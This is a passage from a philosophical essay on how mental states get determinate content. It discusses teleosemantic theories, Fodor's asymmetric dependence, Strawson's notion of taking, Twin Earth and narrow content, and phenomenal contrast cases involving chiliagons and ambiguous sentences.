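Wrong causes and intermediate causes need different treatment. We want to say that someone who thinks "horse" on seeing a zebra has misrepresented the zebra. But someone who thinks "cow" on seeing a cow isn't misrepresenting their retina as a cow, because the thought isn't about the retina.

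### Indicating and having the job of indicating

Fred Dretske's answer starts from a relation he calls *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and suitable background circumstances, the probability of the condition is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that someone is there.

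Indication can't be mistaken but representation can, so Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart fails to pump blood. Theories that use functions in this way are called *teleosemantic*. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts thump as well as pump, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so thumping isn't a function of the heart.

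This excludes pellets, since catching a pellet never fed a frog, but it doesn't settle whether the frog's signal represents food or small dark things. Fodor argued that if the two always went together in ancestral ponds, natural selection can't have favoured detecting one over detecting the other. Teleosemanticists reply that a heart's pumping and thumping also go together, yet only the pumping helped. In the frog's case, though, both features helped. Flies were small and dark, which let the frog detect them, and they were food, which made detecting them worthwhile.

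Dretske found the same problem in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards, where they die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

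Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signs for its state to represent instead, which would rule out light and retinal patterns. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a complete list. The requirement also implies that innate perceptual states can't misrepresent, and Dretske later stopped treating learning as a condition for having content.

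### What the tongue needs and what the eye can detect

On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state means depends on the mechanism that uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, respectively, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. This system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there is frog food there.

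This excludes small dark moving things that aren't food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake. It also seems to exclude light and retinal images, which have never nourished frogs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this second exclusion, because the frog couldn't have caught its food unless light from the food had reached its retina.

A successful catch depended on many other things too. Millikan can leave out oxygen and gravity, because they are present whatever state the frog is in, and a state's content has to vary with the state. Her theory has more trouble leaving out the fact that the fly wasn't carrying a fatal disease. Karen Neander makes this objection with the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors passed on their genes only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply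 that he misrepresents the female if she is infertile or a bat is about to eat her. Millikan replied that the content must also be something the animal can detect, though critics doubt that this removes the unwanted detail.

Paul Pietroski's objection involves imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it.

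Neander instead asks what the visual system evolved to *respond to*. Natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no animal has, and a frog's eyes aren't sensitive to nutritional value. They are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, so the state represents something small, dark and moving, not food. The same reasoning implies that the kimu represent red. It also implies that a frog snapping at a pellet is making no mistake, which Neander thinks is right because nothing in the frog has malfunctioned. A frog with a damaged thalamus does make a mistake when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

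Neander adds a rule about means and ends to exclude light. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to small dark things, not the other way round, so the state represents the things. Taken one step further, the rule would imply that the state represents food, but Neander applies it only to features that the system responds to. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that several critics think the rule fails to exclude light.

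Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines both approaches. Shea holds that a representation must help a system achieve some outcome that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. It must also carry information by correlating with conditions in the world. Its content is the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. The correlation between the frog's state and small dark things helps the frog only because those things are usually food, so this approach favours food, or something close to it, as the content. It also excludes light, because the state's correlation with light helps only because of where the light comes from. But Shea allows that some indeterminacy may remain.

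### Fodor's test

Fodor wanted a theory that didn't rely on evolutionary functions. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, zebras in the mist cause people to think "horse" only because horses cause that thought. If horses stopped causing it, zebras in the mist would stop too, but horses would still cause it if the zebras didn't. The thought is about horses because they are the cause that doesn't depend on the others in this way.

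On Fodor's theory, zebras seen in mist cause the same thought as horses only because horses cause it. Pitt asks why this is so. The obvious explanation is that the thought means "horse" and people mistake the zebra for one, but Fodor can't use it because he is trying to explain meaning. He could answer that his theory only has to identify the pattern of dependence that makes a thought be about horses, whatever causes the pattern. That is a fair reply if the pattern has some cause that doesn't involve meaning, such as the way the visual system recognises shapes.

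Fodor's test seems to have the awkward result that the frog's state represents only a pattern of light. Flies trigger the state because they are small, dark and moving. Large pale flies wouldn't trigger it, but small dark things still would if every fly turned large and pale. So the test excludes flies as the content, and food for the same reason. But small dark things trigger the state only by sending a certain pattern of light to the frog's eye, and that pattern would trigger it even if something else produced it. The test therefore seems to exclude small dark things as well.

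### Flies and fly parts again

These theories make some progress on the problems of wrong causes and intermediate causes, but much less on the problem of properties that always occur together. In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan doubts that small changes to the theories will solve this last problem.

Dan Ryder replies in the same discussion that the best explanation of why a visual tracking system evolved will mention objects rather than their undetached parts, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons without mentioning undetached proton parts. Ryder admits that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others. Lewis made the same assumption, and it worked less well for ruling out rabbit stages than for ruling out stranger candidates.

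Another reply is that the two properties may be one. Having three angles and having three sides always occur together in a closed straight-sided figure, and they may also have exactly the same effects. The thoughts "triangular" and "trilateral" could still differ, because one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. This explains why the thoughts seem different without appealing to how they feel. The reply may also work for Pitt's example, since a rabbit and the whole collection of its undetached parts are arguably the same thing. But a rabbit isn't the same thing as its ear, so the reply doesn't help with Quine's original candidate, a single undetached part.

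### Does the frog need a determinate content?

Some teleosemanticists think the question about the frog has no single answer. Daniel Dennett finds this kind of indeterminacy unproblematic, and Papineau accepts it for animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires. Bergman argues for it on the grounds that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give. Those who want the content to make sense of the frog's behavior tend to choose food, and those who want it to match what the frog can tell apart choose small dark things. Bergman suggests that the frog's state has both contents, because both conditions help explain the success of ancestral frogs.

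Philosophers also disagree about questions that do have answers, so their disagreement here is fairly weak evidence of indeterminacy. But indeterminacy would matter little in this case, because the range of candidate contents is narrow. Nobody thinks the frog's state represents distant helicopters. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) compares the state with a vague word such as "bald", which has no exact boundary but is clearly false of a man with a full head of hair. A frog that understood speech could make good use of a sentence even if it were indeterminate whether it meant "there's a fly over there" or "there's a small dark moving thing over there". Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still holds that indeterminacy "need not mean that anything goes".

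The indeterminacy would be harder to accept if it spread to human beliefs. Bergman argues that learning and reasoning prevent this. A frog that finds pellets unpleasant to swallow might learn to ignore small dark things that appear just after the pop of a BB gun. If its state meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would now fail to register things that were there, so learning would have made it worse at representing its surroundings. It makes more sense to say that the state meant something like food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising food.

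Human beliefs depend on many kinds of evidence, so no single stimulus is plausibly what a belief represents. They also contribute to many kinds of action, so we can't identify a belief's content with whatever makes one particular action succeed. Bergman proposes that the content is the condition that makes the belief useful whatever we do with it. For the belief that there is a cow in the field, that condition is that there is a cow in the field.

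This is a plausible reason to think our beliefs are about cows and not light. But any action that succeeds because there is a cow in the field also succeeds because there are undetached cow parts there. So the proposal doesn't give beliefs contents as fine-grained as the determinacy premise requires.

The frog matters more for Kriegel's step from the argument's conclusion to the moderate phenomenal intentionality theory. That step relies on the premise that all basic intentionality is determinate, and if Bergman is right, the frog's state is a counterexample to it.

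### Footballs, puddles and photons

Strawson, in *Real Intentionality v.2*, thinks that if an animal has no experiences, its states aren't really about anything. Otherwise, he argues, nearly everything would be about something. Every effect carries information about its cause, as the flight of a football does about the kick. On whether photographs are about anything, he writes, "If any photo has it, so does any photon." He thinks a puddle reflecting the moon seems a better case of representation than the football because we imagine someone looking at the puddle from the right place. Without an observer, there is only water and light, and light is just one of the many things that affect the puddle.

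States without experience would also be about far too many things. If E carries information about D, D about C, C about B and B about A, then E is about all four.

Both charges work against theories that treat carrying information as enough for being about something, but Dretske, Millikan and Neander also require a function. Strawson admits that tying content to functions that serve survival would exclude "99.9 recurring per cent" of the unwanted cases. But he objects that it would still include individual cells and embryos, whose complicated reactions he thinks are not deeply different from the behaviour of an animal hunting for food.

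A teleosemanticist can accept that cells may represent their surroundings in a minimal way. Biologists often describe cells as detecting and signalling things. Strawson expects the boundary of intentionality to be metaphysically fundamental, but the two sides disagree about that. A heart, unlike a stone, has the function of pumping blood, even though the difference between them isn't fundamental in physics. The objection that there are too many candidate contents is stronger, because even function theories have trouble explaining why the frog represents the fly rather than the light it reflects.

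Strawson also objects that function theories make content depend too much on history. He imagines Fluke, a robot that forms by cosmic accident and is physically identical to one that engineers built to collect purple pyramids. Donald Davidson's better-known example is Swampman, a physical copy of Davidson that forms when particles happen to collide. Swampman talks like Davidson and could fool Davidson's family, but his brain has no evolutionary history, so teleosemantics implies that he has no thoughts.

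Some teleosemanticists reply that their theory describes what intentionality is in actual creatures, and that intuitions about freak cases aren't good evidence against it. But if experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman can have a sensation of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would then presumably *seem to him* that he sees something red. This seeming looks like an intentional state. Dretske avoided the problem by holding that Swampman isn't conscious either, which many people find even harder to believe.

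Another of Strawson's examples is a *Pure Observer*, a conscious being that watches the world but can't act on it. It could form a false belief about the weather and later realise its mistake, even though its survival never depends on such beliefs. If Swampman and the Pure Observer have thoughts, then thoughts don't require biological functions. But a biological function could still be enough for representation in unconscious frogs, even if conscious beings' thoughts get their content from another source.

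### Taking a thought to be about a moose

Strawson illustrates his own solution to the stopping problem with Lucy, who is thinking about Mandy, a moose she has seen. Light and nerve signals were also among the causes of her thought, but the thought is about Mandy. Strawson says this is because Lucy's experience includes her *taking* it to be an experience of that particular moose. This taking is part of what it is like to have the thought, not a second thought about it, and it determines which of the thought's causes the thought is about.

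What someone takes an object to be is sometimes partly wrong. If Lucy sees a rock in the mist and takes it to be Mandy, that mistake can't be what makes her experience about the rock. But she also takes it to be a physical object over there in the mist, and this is enough to pick out the rock.

Pitt applies the idea to all three problems. He holds that our concepts are about what we take them to be about, and that we know by introspection that we mean horses, not zebras seen through mist or patterns on the retina.

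Strawson thinks taking also explains how we can be wrong. If someone secretly moved you from the real world to a perfect simulator, you would be wrong about your surroundings because you would take yourself to be seeing real objects. A robot moved the same way would get nothing wrong, he says, because its states were never more about pyramids than about the inputs to its control system. But a teleosemanticist would say a frog in the simulator does get something wrong, since its state is supposed to occur when there is food and there isn't any. So this contrast persuades only someone who already rejects teleosemantics.

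The idea of taking is also unclear, and it faces the same dilemma as the feeling of meaning plus. If taking a thought to be about Mandy is representing it *as* being about Mandy, we need to know why that representation involves Mandy and not the light she reflects. If the taking has no content of its own, it is hard to see how it could single out one cause.

Strawson seems to choose the second option. He says the felt character of a thought, considered apart from its causes, can no more be true or false than a sensation can. He answers the objection that he is explaining intentionality in terms of intent by saying that this isn't really circular, and that even if it is, it usefully reminds philosophers that intentionality belongs with experience. He answers the objection that this is magic by repeating that experience just can do it. He compares the change to suddenly seeing what a puzzle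 picture shows. He also describes staring at a scene until it dissolves into patches of colour, then coming to and seeing buildings and leaves again.

These familiar experiences support the claim that seeing something *as* a building differs from seeing patches of colour. But, as with grouping and attention, the feel of these experiences could be a by-product of how the brain classifies the scene.

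The circularity is easiest to see in the case of a zebra seen through mist. Someone who mistakes it for a horse may have exactly the experience they would have had if it were a horse, so we need a reason to say that the experience means "horse" and not "horse or horse-like zebra". We can't give as the reason that the person takes the animal to be a horse, because taking something to be a horse already involves a thought that excludes zebras.

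The idea is more convincing for intermediate causes. Michelle Montague, whom Pitt discusses, holds that a perception is of a thing only if it represents enough of that thing's features correctly. Seeing an elephant is nothing like seeing retinal cells, so the experience isn't of the cells. But this argument relies on visual experience, not on a special feel of thinking. A physical explanation is also possible. If you represented a chair across the room as a pattern on your retina, you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it, so perhaps a state is about the chair partly because of how it guides your movement.

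Even on Strawson's view, taking doesn't fully determine what a thought is about. Louis has an experience exactly like Lucy's, with the same dispositions, but a freak brainstorm caused his, and he has never had any contact with moose. Strawson says that Lucy is thinking about Mandy and Louis isn't, and that the only relevant difference is what caused their experiences.

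## Water on Twin Earth: what experience alone could fix

Lucy and Louis have matching experiences, but only Lucy is thinking about a real moose. In 1975, Hilary Putnam used a similar pair of thinkers in what became the best-known argument for wide content. He imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound from H₂O, abbreviated XYZ. Its people speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences of drinking, washing and rain. Yet Putnam held that the Earth speaker's word referred to H₂O and the double's to XYZ.

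The example has two problems. Human bodies are mostly water, so the double can't be an exact physical copy. Horgan and Tienson point out that today's doubles wouldn't have exactly the same thoughts, since people on Earth sometimes think that water is H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids both problems by using people instead of liquids. Alice lives on Earth, Twin Alice lives on a faraway copy of it, and their experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. Each has a brother called Bob. When either woman thinks "Bob is happy", her thought is true if her own brother is happy.

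The difficulty for the phenomenal intentionality theory is short:

1. Alice and Twin Alice have thoughts with the same phenomenal character.
2. Alice's thought is about Bob, and Twin Alice's is about Twin Bob.
3. So phenomenal character doesn't by itself fix whom a thought is about.

The first premise assumes that phenomenal character is intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. Most defenders of the theory accept this. The argument shows that something besides Alice's experience, presumably her history with Bob, helps to settle whom she has in mind. It doesn't show that whom she has in mind is indeterminate.

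Horgan and Tienson treat "cat" as the name of a *natural kind*: it applies to anything of the same kind as certain familiar creatures, even if nobody knows what makes them that kind. They borrow a story from Putnam in which the "cats" on Twin Earth are robots controlled from Twin Mars. The thought "Cats are animals" is then true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, although it feels the same to thinkers on both planets. If "rabbit" also names a natural kind, the same can happen with thoughts about rabbits, the standard example of what experience is supposed to settle. Suppose that the "rabbits" on Twin Earth are robots, and that Alice and Twin Alice each think "Rabbits are animals."

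### Two contents for one thought

Horgan and Tienson reply that Putnam showed only that not all meaning is in the head, so some may be. On their view, Alice's thought involves *grounding presuppositions*, such as that there is a natural kind to which certain small, furry, hopping creatures belong. Her experience alone determines what it would take to satisfy this presupposition, while her surroundings determine what actually satisfies it, or comes near enough.

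Her thought therefore has two truth conditions. The narrow one, which she shares with Twin Alice, is that there is such a kind and that its members are animals. The wide one is that rabbits are animals, while Twin Alice's is that the robots are. Horgan and Tienson add a *Cartesian duplicate*, who has the same experiences but is completely deluded, like the victim of Descartes's evil deceiver. The duplicate has never had any contact with such creatures, so its thought has only the narrow content.

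On this account, the surroundings settle whether Alice is thinking about rabbits or robots, but not whether she is thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since any place that has one has the other. Any answer to the second question has to come from the presupposition, and so from experience. But the presupposition concerns a kind of *creature*, and Quine could ask whether it concerns a kind of undetached creature part instead. The two-level account gives no new reason to think experience rules this out.

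Loar claims less for narrow content. Suppose you seem to see a series of lemons that look exactly alike, and you think of each one, "That's yellow." Afterwards you learn that some were hallucinations. Your thoughts still seem to have presented their objects in the same way, because each purported to pick something out. Loar calls this shared feature *directedness*. It can't be a relation to a lemon, because in some cases there was no lemon.

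Loar extends the idea to kinds. A person who can recognise a species of elm without knowing its name may wonder whether there are trees of that kind in Philadelphia. In a world where a different species looked just the same, the same concept would pick out that species. Loar concludes that narrow content concerns how a thought presents things, and that external relations determine its reference and truth conditions. So Alice's experience settles how her thought presents a kind, but not which kind it is or what would make the thought true.

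A thought can present its object in a definite way even when there is no definite fact about what the object is. If external relations don't distinguish rabbits from rabbit parts, Loar's directedness has to. The lemon example shows that a successful thought and an unsuccessful one can have something in common, but it doesn't show that directedness can make this distinction.

### One content in different contexts

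Farkas (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, asks why anyone who accepts narrow content should need a second kind. The thought "The inventor of bifocals was a man" is about Benjamin Franklin, and it is true. If his wife Deborah had invented them instead, someone with exactly your experiences would have a thought about Deborah, and it would be false. Even philosophers who believe in wide content usually say that the two thoughts have the same content, which picks out different people depending on the facts.

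Farkas treats names in a similar way. A thought may be about Bill Clinton because a causal chain links the event at which he got his name to the thinker's use of it. But Farkas takes this chain to be part of the context in which we evaluate the thought, not part of its content. Farkas compares this with John MacFarlane's work on context. "Chiara is tall" might have the same content in Hungary and Holland, but be true by Hungarian standards of height and false by Dutch ones.

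The Stanford Encyclopedia, which attributes views of this general type to Charles Siewert and Kriegel as well, models such a content as a function that takes a possible world W and a context C and returns true or false. A simple version for the rabbit thought would be:

f(W, C) = true, if the kind that the thinker's use of "rabbit" is connected to in C consists of animals in W

f(W, C) = false, otherwise

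Alice and Twin Alice share a function, f, which returns true for Alice's context and false for Twin Alice's. Experience makes only this function determinate, and the function itself involves neither rabbits nor robots.

One objection is that this ignores the differences between names and descriptions. Farkas answers that using an expression as a name feels different from using it as a description, and that this feeling determines whether we should look for a causal chain or for whatever fits the description. Farkas suggests trying both uses with "the Holy Roman Empire". In support, Farkas imagines a disembodied duplicate of Kripke, who would reach Kripke's conclusions about names from how things seem alone. This makes it plausible that a thinker can detect the difference from the inside. But the duplicate also shares Kripke's dispositions to reason with names, and these dispositions, rather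 than the feeling, could determine whether an expression is used as a name or a description.

The main advantage Farkas claims for her view is that people can say what they think. On the two-level account, the narrow content of "Bob is happy" is something like "the person around here with these characteristics who goes by 'Bob' is happy", but no such paraphrase is exactly right. Farkas holds that the thought has only one content, which "Bob is happy" expresses. Searle's theory, which Kriegel had suggested as another way to avoid wide content, doesn't serve this purpose. On that theory, Alice's thoughts about other things involve Alice herself, so she and Twin Alice would share hardly any thoughts about particular people.

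The dispute between one content and two is partly about what to call "content", since both sides agree that experience and surroundings together determine reference. Farkas argues for the narrower use on the grounds that what a thought is about may reveal little about the thinker's mind. For example, Oedipus had many thoughts about Jocasta, who was his mother, but he didn't think of her as his mother.

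In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt attacks the reasons for believing in wide content. One reason comes from Tyler Burge's example of a patient, whom Pitt calls Anna, who tells her doctor that she has arthritis in her thigh. In English, "arthritis" applies only to joints, so she is wrong. Had she grown up among people who used the word for muscle ailments too, the same words would have expressed a different belief, even if nothing inside her had been different. Burge concludes that a person's community helps to determine what she believes. Pitt points out that Burge's argument works only if Anna literally believes that she has arthritis in her thigh. We naturally describe her that way, but Pitt denies that natural descriptions are always literally true.

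Pitt also argues that wide content would make people absurdly inconsistent. He adapts an example from Loar in which Paul thinks that some of the creatures people call cats are really giant salamanders, and that his neighbour owns one of these. When Paul mutters that "that cat" is stalking crickets, his aunt reports that he believes there is a cat in the neighbour's yard. If her report is literally true, then a single belief of Paul's represents the creature as both a mammal and an amphibian.

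This is a good objection to the social content that Loar accepted, which can conflict with the thinker's own conception. It is weaker against Horgan and Tienson, because their wide content is whatever satisfies the narrow content, or nearly does. Pitt's position also faces a problem in the robot case. If nothing outside Twin Alice contributes to her thought, one option is to say that she and Alice both think, truly, that rabbits are animals, and that Twin Alice's mistake is to take the robots for rabbits. But then everyone on Twin Earth has always been wrong to call the robots in their gardens "rabbits".

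### Experiences that include their objects

A few philosophers reject the premise that Alice and Twin Alice have the same experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions John Campbell, and also Takuya Niikawa and Giulia Martina, who combine phenomenal intentionality with *naive realism*. On this view, the thing you see is itself part of your experience. So Alice looking at a rabbit and Twin Alice looking at a robot have different experiences, although neither could tell.

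This allows experience to fix wide content, at least in perception. But it doesn't help much with the determinacy argument, because if a rabbit is part of an experience, so are its undetached parts. Horgan and Tienson also relied on introspection to show that thoughts have felt differences. If experiences can differ in ways that introspection can't detect, it is less clear what we can learn about their content from introspection.

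| View | What experience settles about "Rabbits are animals" | What settles that Alice means rabbits, not robots |
|---|---|---|
| Horgan and Tienson | A narrow truth condition about a kind of small, furry creature | The kind that satisfies it where she lives |
| Loar | A way of presenting a kind, without truth conditions | Causal and social relations |
| Farkas | The thought's only content | The context, which is not part of the content |
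| Pitt | The thought's only content | Nothing outside her contributes to what she means |
| Naive realism | A content that can include the rabbit she sees | The rabbit, as part of her experience |

### The brain in a vat

Everyone in the table except the naive realist relies on narrow content, and the main support for it is another thought experiment. In it, scientists keep a copy of your brain alive in a vat, and a computer gives it the same stimulation that your brain gets from your body. If you believe you are lying on a beach sipping a frappé, it seems that the brain believes this too. Your belief may be true while the brain's is false, but your mental lives appear to match. If so, some content doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings.

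Horgan and Tienson support this with an argument about causes. Things in the world affect your experience only by stimulating your sense organs, and your sense organs affect it only by sending signals along your nerves. If a computer sent the same signals, your experience would be the same. They conclude that experience depends on things outside the brain only as causes. Since experience constitutes a kind of content, the same is true of that content.

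The causal facts alone don't establish this. The sun burns skin only through the radiation that reaches it, and a lamp could leave skin in exactly the same state, but a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Horgan and Tienson therefore also need the claim that the nature of an experience, unlike that of a sunburn, doesn't depend on what caused it. They regard this as "self-evident to reflective introspection".

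Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, doubts that we can easily conceive of a brain in a vat with your visual experience. Susan Hurley, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë have argued that perceiving means actively exploring one's surroundings with one's body. For someone who accepts this, the brain in a vat is no easier to conceive of than a box of air with the same experience. Wilson asks how the pressure of a chair against the lower back would feel to a being that has never had a back. He admits that his own commitment to wide content may make the question hard for him. But Loar's prior commitments may likewise make it easy for Loar, so the thought experiment can't show which of them is right.

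The objection is fair against anyone who relies on imagination alone. Dreams give the other side some independent support, since people vividly experience running and climbing while lying in bed. But dreamers have bodies and have used them, so dreams don't show that a brain that had never had a body could have such experiences.

If Wilson is right, phenomenal character may be partly wide, as naive realists think. Alice and Twin Alice would then be less of a problem for the theory, but Loar, Horgan, Tienson, Farkas and Pitt would lose the narrow content they rely on.

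### Two people, one witch

Clutton and Sandgren (2019), in *A New Puzzle for Phenomenal Intentionality*, argue that the usual replies to Twin Earth work less well when a thought has nothing to refer to. In their example, Jack and Jill read a newspaper report that a witch is terrorising their village. Jack thinks she has been harming the mares, and Jill thinks she has been killing the sows. They are thinking about the same witch even though she doesn't exist, which Peter Geach called *intentional identity*.

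Alice and Twin Alice think about different people because there are two Bobs. In Jack's case, there is no witch who could play a similar role. Abstract or merely possible witches don't seem to help, because there are far too many of them and Jack has no causal connection with one rather than another.

Jack's and Jill's thoughts can be about the same witch without feeling exactly alike, because Jack might think of her as evil and Jill might think of her as well-meaning but misguided. Clutton and Sandgren argue that feeling similar isn't enough to make two thoughts about the same thing. Suppose you see a hooded man at a bar and judge that he is tall. You also have an opinion about your brother's table tennis. The two thoughts are about the same person only if the hooded man is your brother. But each thought feels the same whether he is or not, so they are equally similar in both cases.

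A case from Walter Edelberg adds a complication. Suppose Jack thinks one witch harmed the mares and killed the sows, while Jill comes to believe that a second witch killed the sows. Given what Jack believes, his thought about the witch who harmed the mares is about the same witch as Jill's thought about the sow-killer, but given what Jill believes, it is not. It is hard to see how a fixed degree of similarity could give both answers.

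Farkas might say that the thoughts have a special feel that tells us how to evaluate names that refer to nothing. But people often don't know that a name is empty. Astronomers once believed in Vulcan, a planet supposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, and they should have noticed their mistake if empty names had a feel of their own.

The obvious explanation is that both thoughts came from the same newspaper report, and Clutton and Sandgren say that most theories of intentional identity give causal chains like this a central role. If a newspaper in a distant village happened to invent a witch in exactly the same words, a reader there could have the same experiences as Jack without thinking about the witch that Jill is thinking about. So even when there is no real object for thoughts to differ about, experience doesn't settle whether two people have the same thing in mind.

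Horgan and Tienson can accept this by counting newspapers as part of the environment. Clutton and Sandgren reply that the theory then explains less than its defenders promised. Those defenders had expected it to do especially well with empty thoughts, where there seems to be little to explain except how things appear to the thinker. Clutton and Sandgren leave open whether someone could develop a better account of phenomenal similarity.

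### What is left for experience to settle

The determinacy argument began from the claim that we think about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. But for a thought to be about rabbits, something also has to exclude robots that look like them, and on most of these views experience doesn't do that. So the experience premise, that only experience could fix content if the physical facts didn't, has to be restricted to narrow content, and so does the determinacy premise.

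This makes the determinacy premise less obvious. It seemed certain that we think about rabbits, but that is an ordinary content, which our surroundings help to settle. It is odd to be equally certain that our narrow contents are determinate if, as Horgan and Tienson allow, we can't always state them in a manageable form. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) likewise objects that Horgan and Tienson don't make clear which kind of content experience is supposed to fix.

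They have a reasonable reply. On their account, wide content is whatever satisfies narrow content, so if the narrow content left open whether Alice was thinking about creatures or creature parts, her wide content would be indeterminate too. Anyone who is sure that her ordinary thoughts are determinate should therefore accept that her narrow content is determinate. This reply works only if the two-level account is true, and it doesn't show that experience makes the narrow content determinate.

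The best examples for the argument would be contents that don't change between Earth and Twin Earth. "Picture" looks like one, since pictures have no hidden nature for chemists or biologists to discover, and Horgan and Tienson say that experience determines what counts as a picture. But Burge describes a man who knows perfectly well what "sofa" means and comes to doubt that sofas are furniture. Burge thinks the man still has the same concept of a sofa as everyone else, because of how his community uses the word. If "picture" works like "sofa", experience alone doesn't fix its content.

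Shape seems a better candidate, because experience appears to present it directly. Colin McGinn imagined Percy, who has a certain inner state when he sees round things, and a double who has the same state when he sees square things but treats them as if they were round. McGinn thought the double was misperceiving the squares, so both of them represent roundness, whatever causes the state. Wilson, following Martin Davies and Elizabeth Fricker, replies that this verdict depends on the double's behaviour. If the double is a brain in a vat and does nothing, it may be better not to say that he represents any particular shape.

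Loar agrees with Horgan and Tienson about phenomenal intentionality but not about shape. He thinks our concepts of curves and of one thing being between two others depend partly on pointing, in perception, to relations "of that general sort", and which relations those are depends on what we actually see. So for Loar, an isolated brain has experiences that purport to be about space, but its thoughts don't refer to spatial relations.

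Number is the safest of the three. No planet has a number two that seems like ours but has a different inner nature, and Loar groups mathematical concepts with "and" and "all", whose reference doesn't vary with the thinker's surroundings. But he explains that having the right role in reasoning is enough for a concept to express "and", whatever it feels like to use it. If the same explanation works for addition, experience isn't needed to fix the content of that concept. If it fails because our reasoning is finite and fits quus-N as well as plus, experience still has to determine which one we mean, and Twin Earth gives no reason to think that it can.

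## Shapes with a thousand and a million sides: is experience fine enough?

If experience fixes which number someone is thinking about, thoughts about different numbers have to feel different. This is easy to believe about two and three, since people can picture two or three things, but harder to believe about a thousand and a million.

A *chiliagon* is a figure with a thousand sides, and a *megagon* has a million. Descartes used the chiliagon in 1641 to distinguish understanding from imagining. He could understand a chiliagon as well as he understood a triangle, but his blurred mental picture of it would have fitted a figure with ten thousand sides equally well. Looking at the shapes doesn't help either, because both look like circles. In a regular chiliagon two metres across, the middle of each side is only about five thousandths of a millimetre inside the circle that runs through the corners.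 In a megagon of the same size, the gap is smaller than an atom.

### The same shape and the same word

Mendelovici (2010), in *Mental Representation and Closely Conflated Topics*, used these shapes to look for thoughts that differ in content but not in imagery. Thinking "chiliagon" and then "megagon" doesn't work, because the words sound different in one's head. So in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman mistakenly uses "megagon" to mean chiliagon. She looks at a chiliagon while you look at a megagon, and you both think, "That's a megagon." The shapes look the same, and the same words go through your heads. If the two thoughts still feel different, the difference probably comes from what you are each thinking.

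Neither of you can say whether the two thoughts feel different, because each of you has only one of them. One person could have both by misusing the word for years and then learning its proper meaning, but that person would then have to compare a present thought with a remembered one. Keeping the words the same therefore rules out the direct comparison that introspection is supposed to make.

The obvious reason to say that the woman means a thousand sides is that she would answer "a thousand" if you asked her how many sides a megagon has. (Burge might deny that she means this, since on his view her community's use of "megagon" helps to determine what she thinks.) If she says "a thousand" to herself while looking at the shape, her inner speech differs from yours. If she doesn't, her thought seems to differ from yours because of what she is disposed to say, whether or not it also feels different.

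Horgan and Tienson connect the content of a belief with the ways the believer could check it. Here the two of you would check by counting the sides, and you would expect different totals. They say that a person who consciously has a belief understands that such checks are possible, even if this is not an explicit part of the experience. Bailey and Richards object that this comes close to giving up the theory. If the understanding isn't part of what the thought feels like, then the thought's truth conditions, rather than its feel, distinguish it from other thoughts.

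### Hearing a sentence in two ways

The claim that thinking has a feel of its own can mean two things. A phenomenology is *proprietary* to thought if it occurs only in thinking, and so isn't sensory. It is *individuative* if thoughts differ in feel exactly when they differ in content. If every thought came with a general feeling of either understanding or confusion, those feelings would be proprietary but wouldn't distinguish thoughts of chiliagons from thoughts of megagons. A different mental picture for each thought would distinguish them, but the pictures would be sensory.

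Most of the evidence for both claims comes from *phenomenal contrast cases*, pairs of experiences that seem to have the same sensory character but differ in what the person thinks or understands. Horgan and Tienson give the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring," which can be about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them. They also give "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs," which sounds like nonsense until one hears "dog" as a verb meaning "follow". It then means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Charles Siewert compares reading a difficult passage without taking it in and reading it with understanding. Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, one of whom speaks only French and the other only English.

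The examples from Siewert and Strawson support at most the existence of a general feeling of understanding, which one reader or listener has and the other lacks. Kriegel therefore imagines two languages whose words happen to look and sound alike, so that the same text is a report of a faraway war in one and a children's bedtime story in the other. A speaker of each language reads the text and understands it, so a general feeling of understanding can't explain any difference between their experiences.

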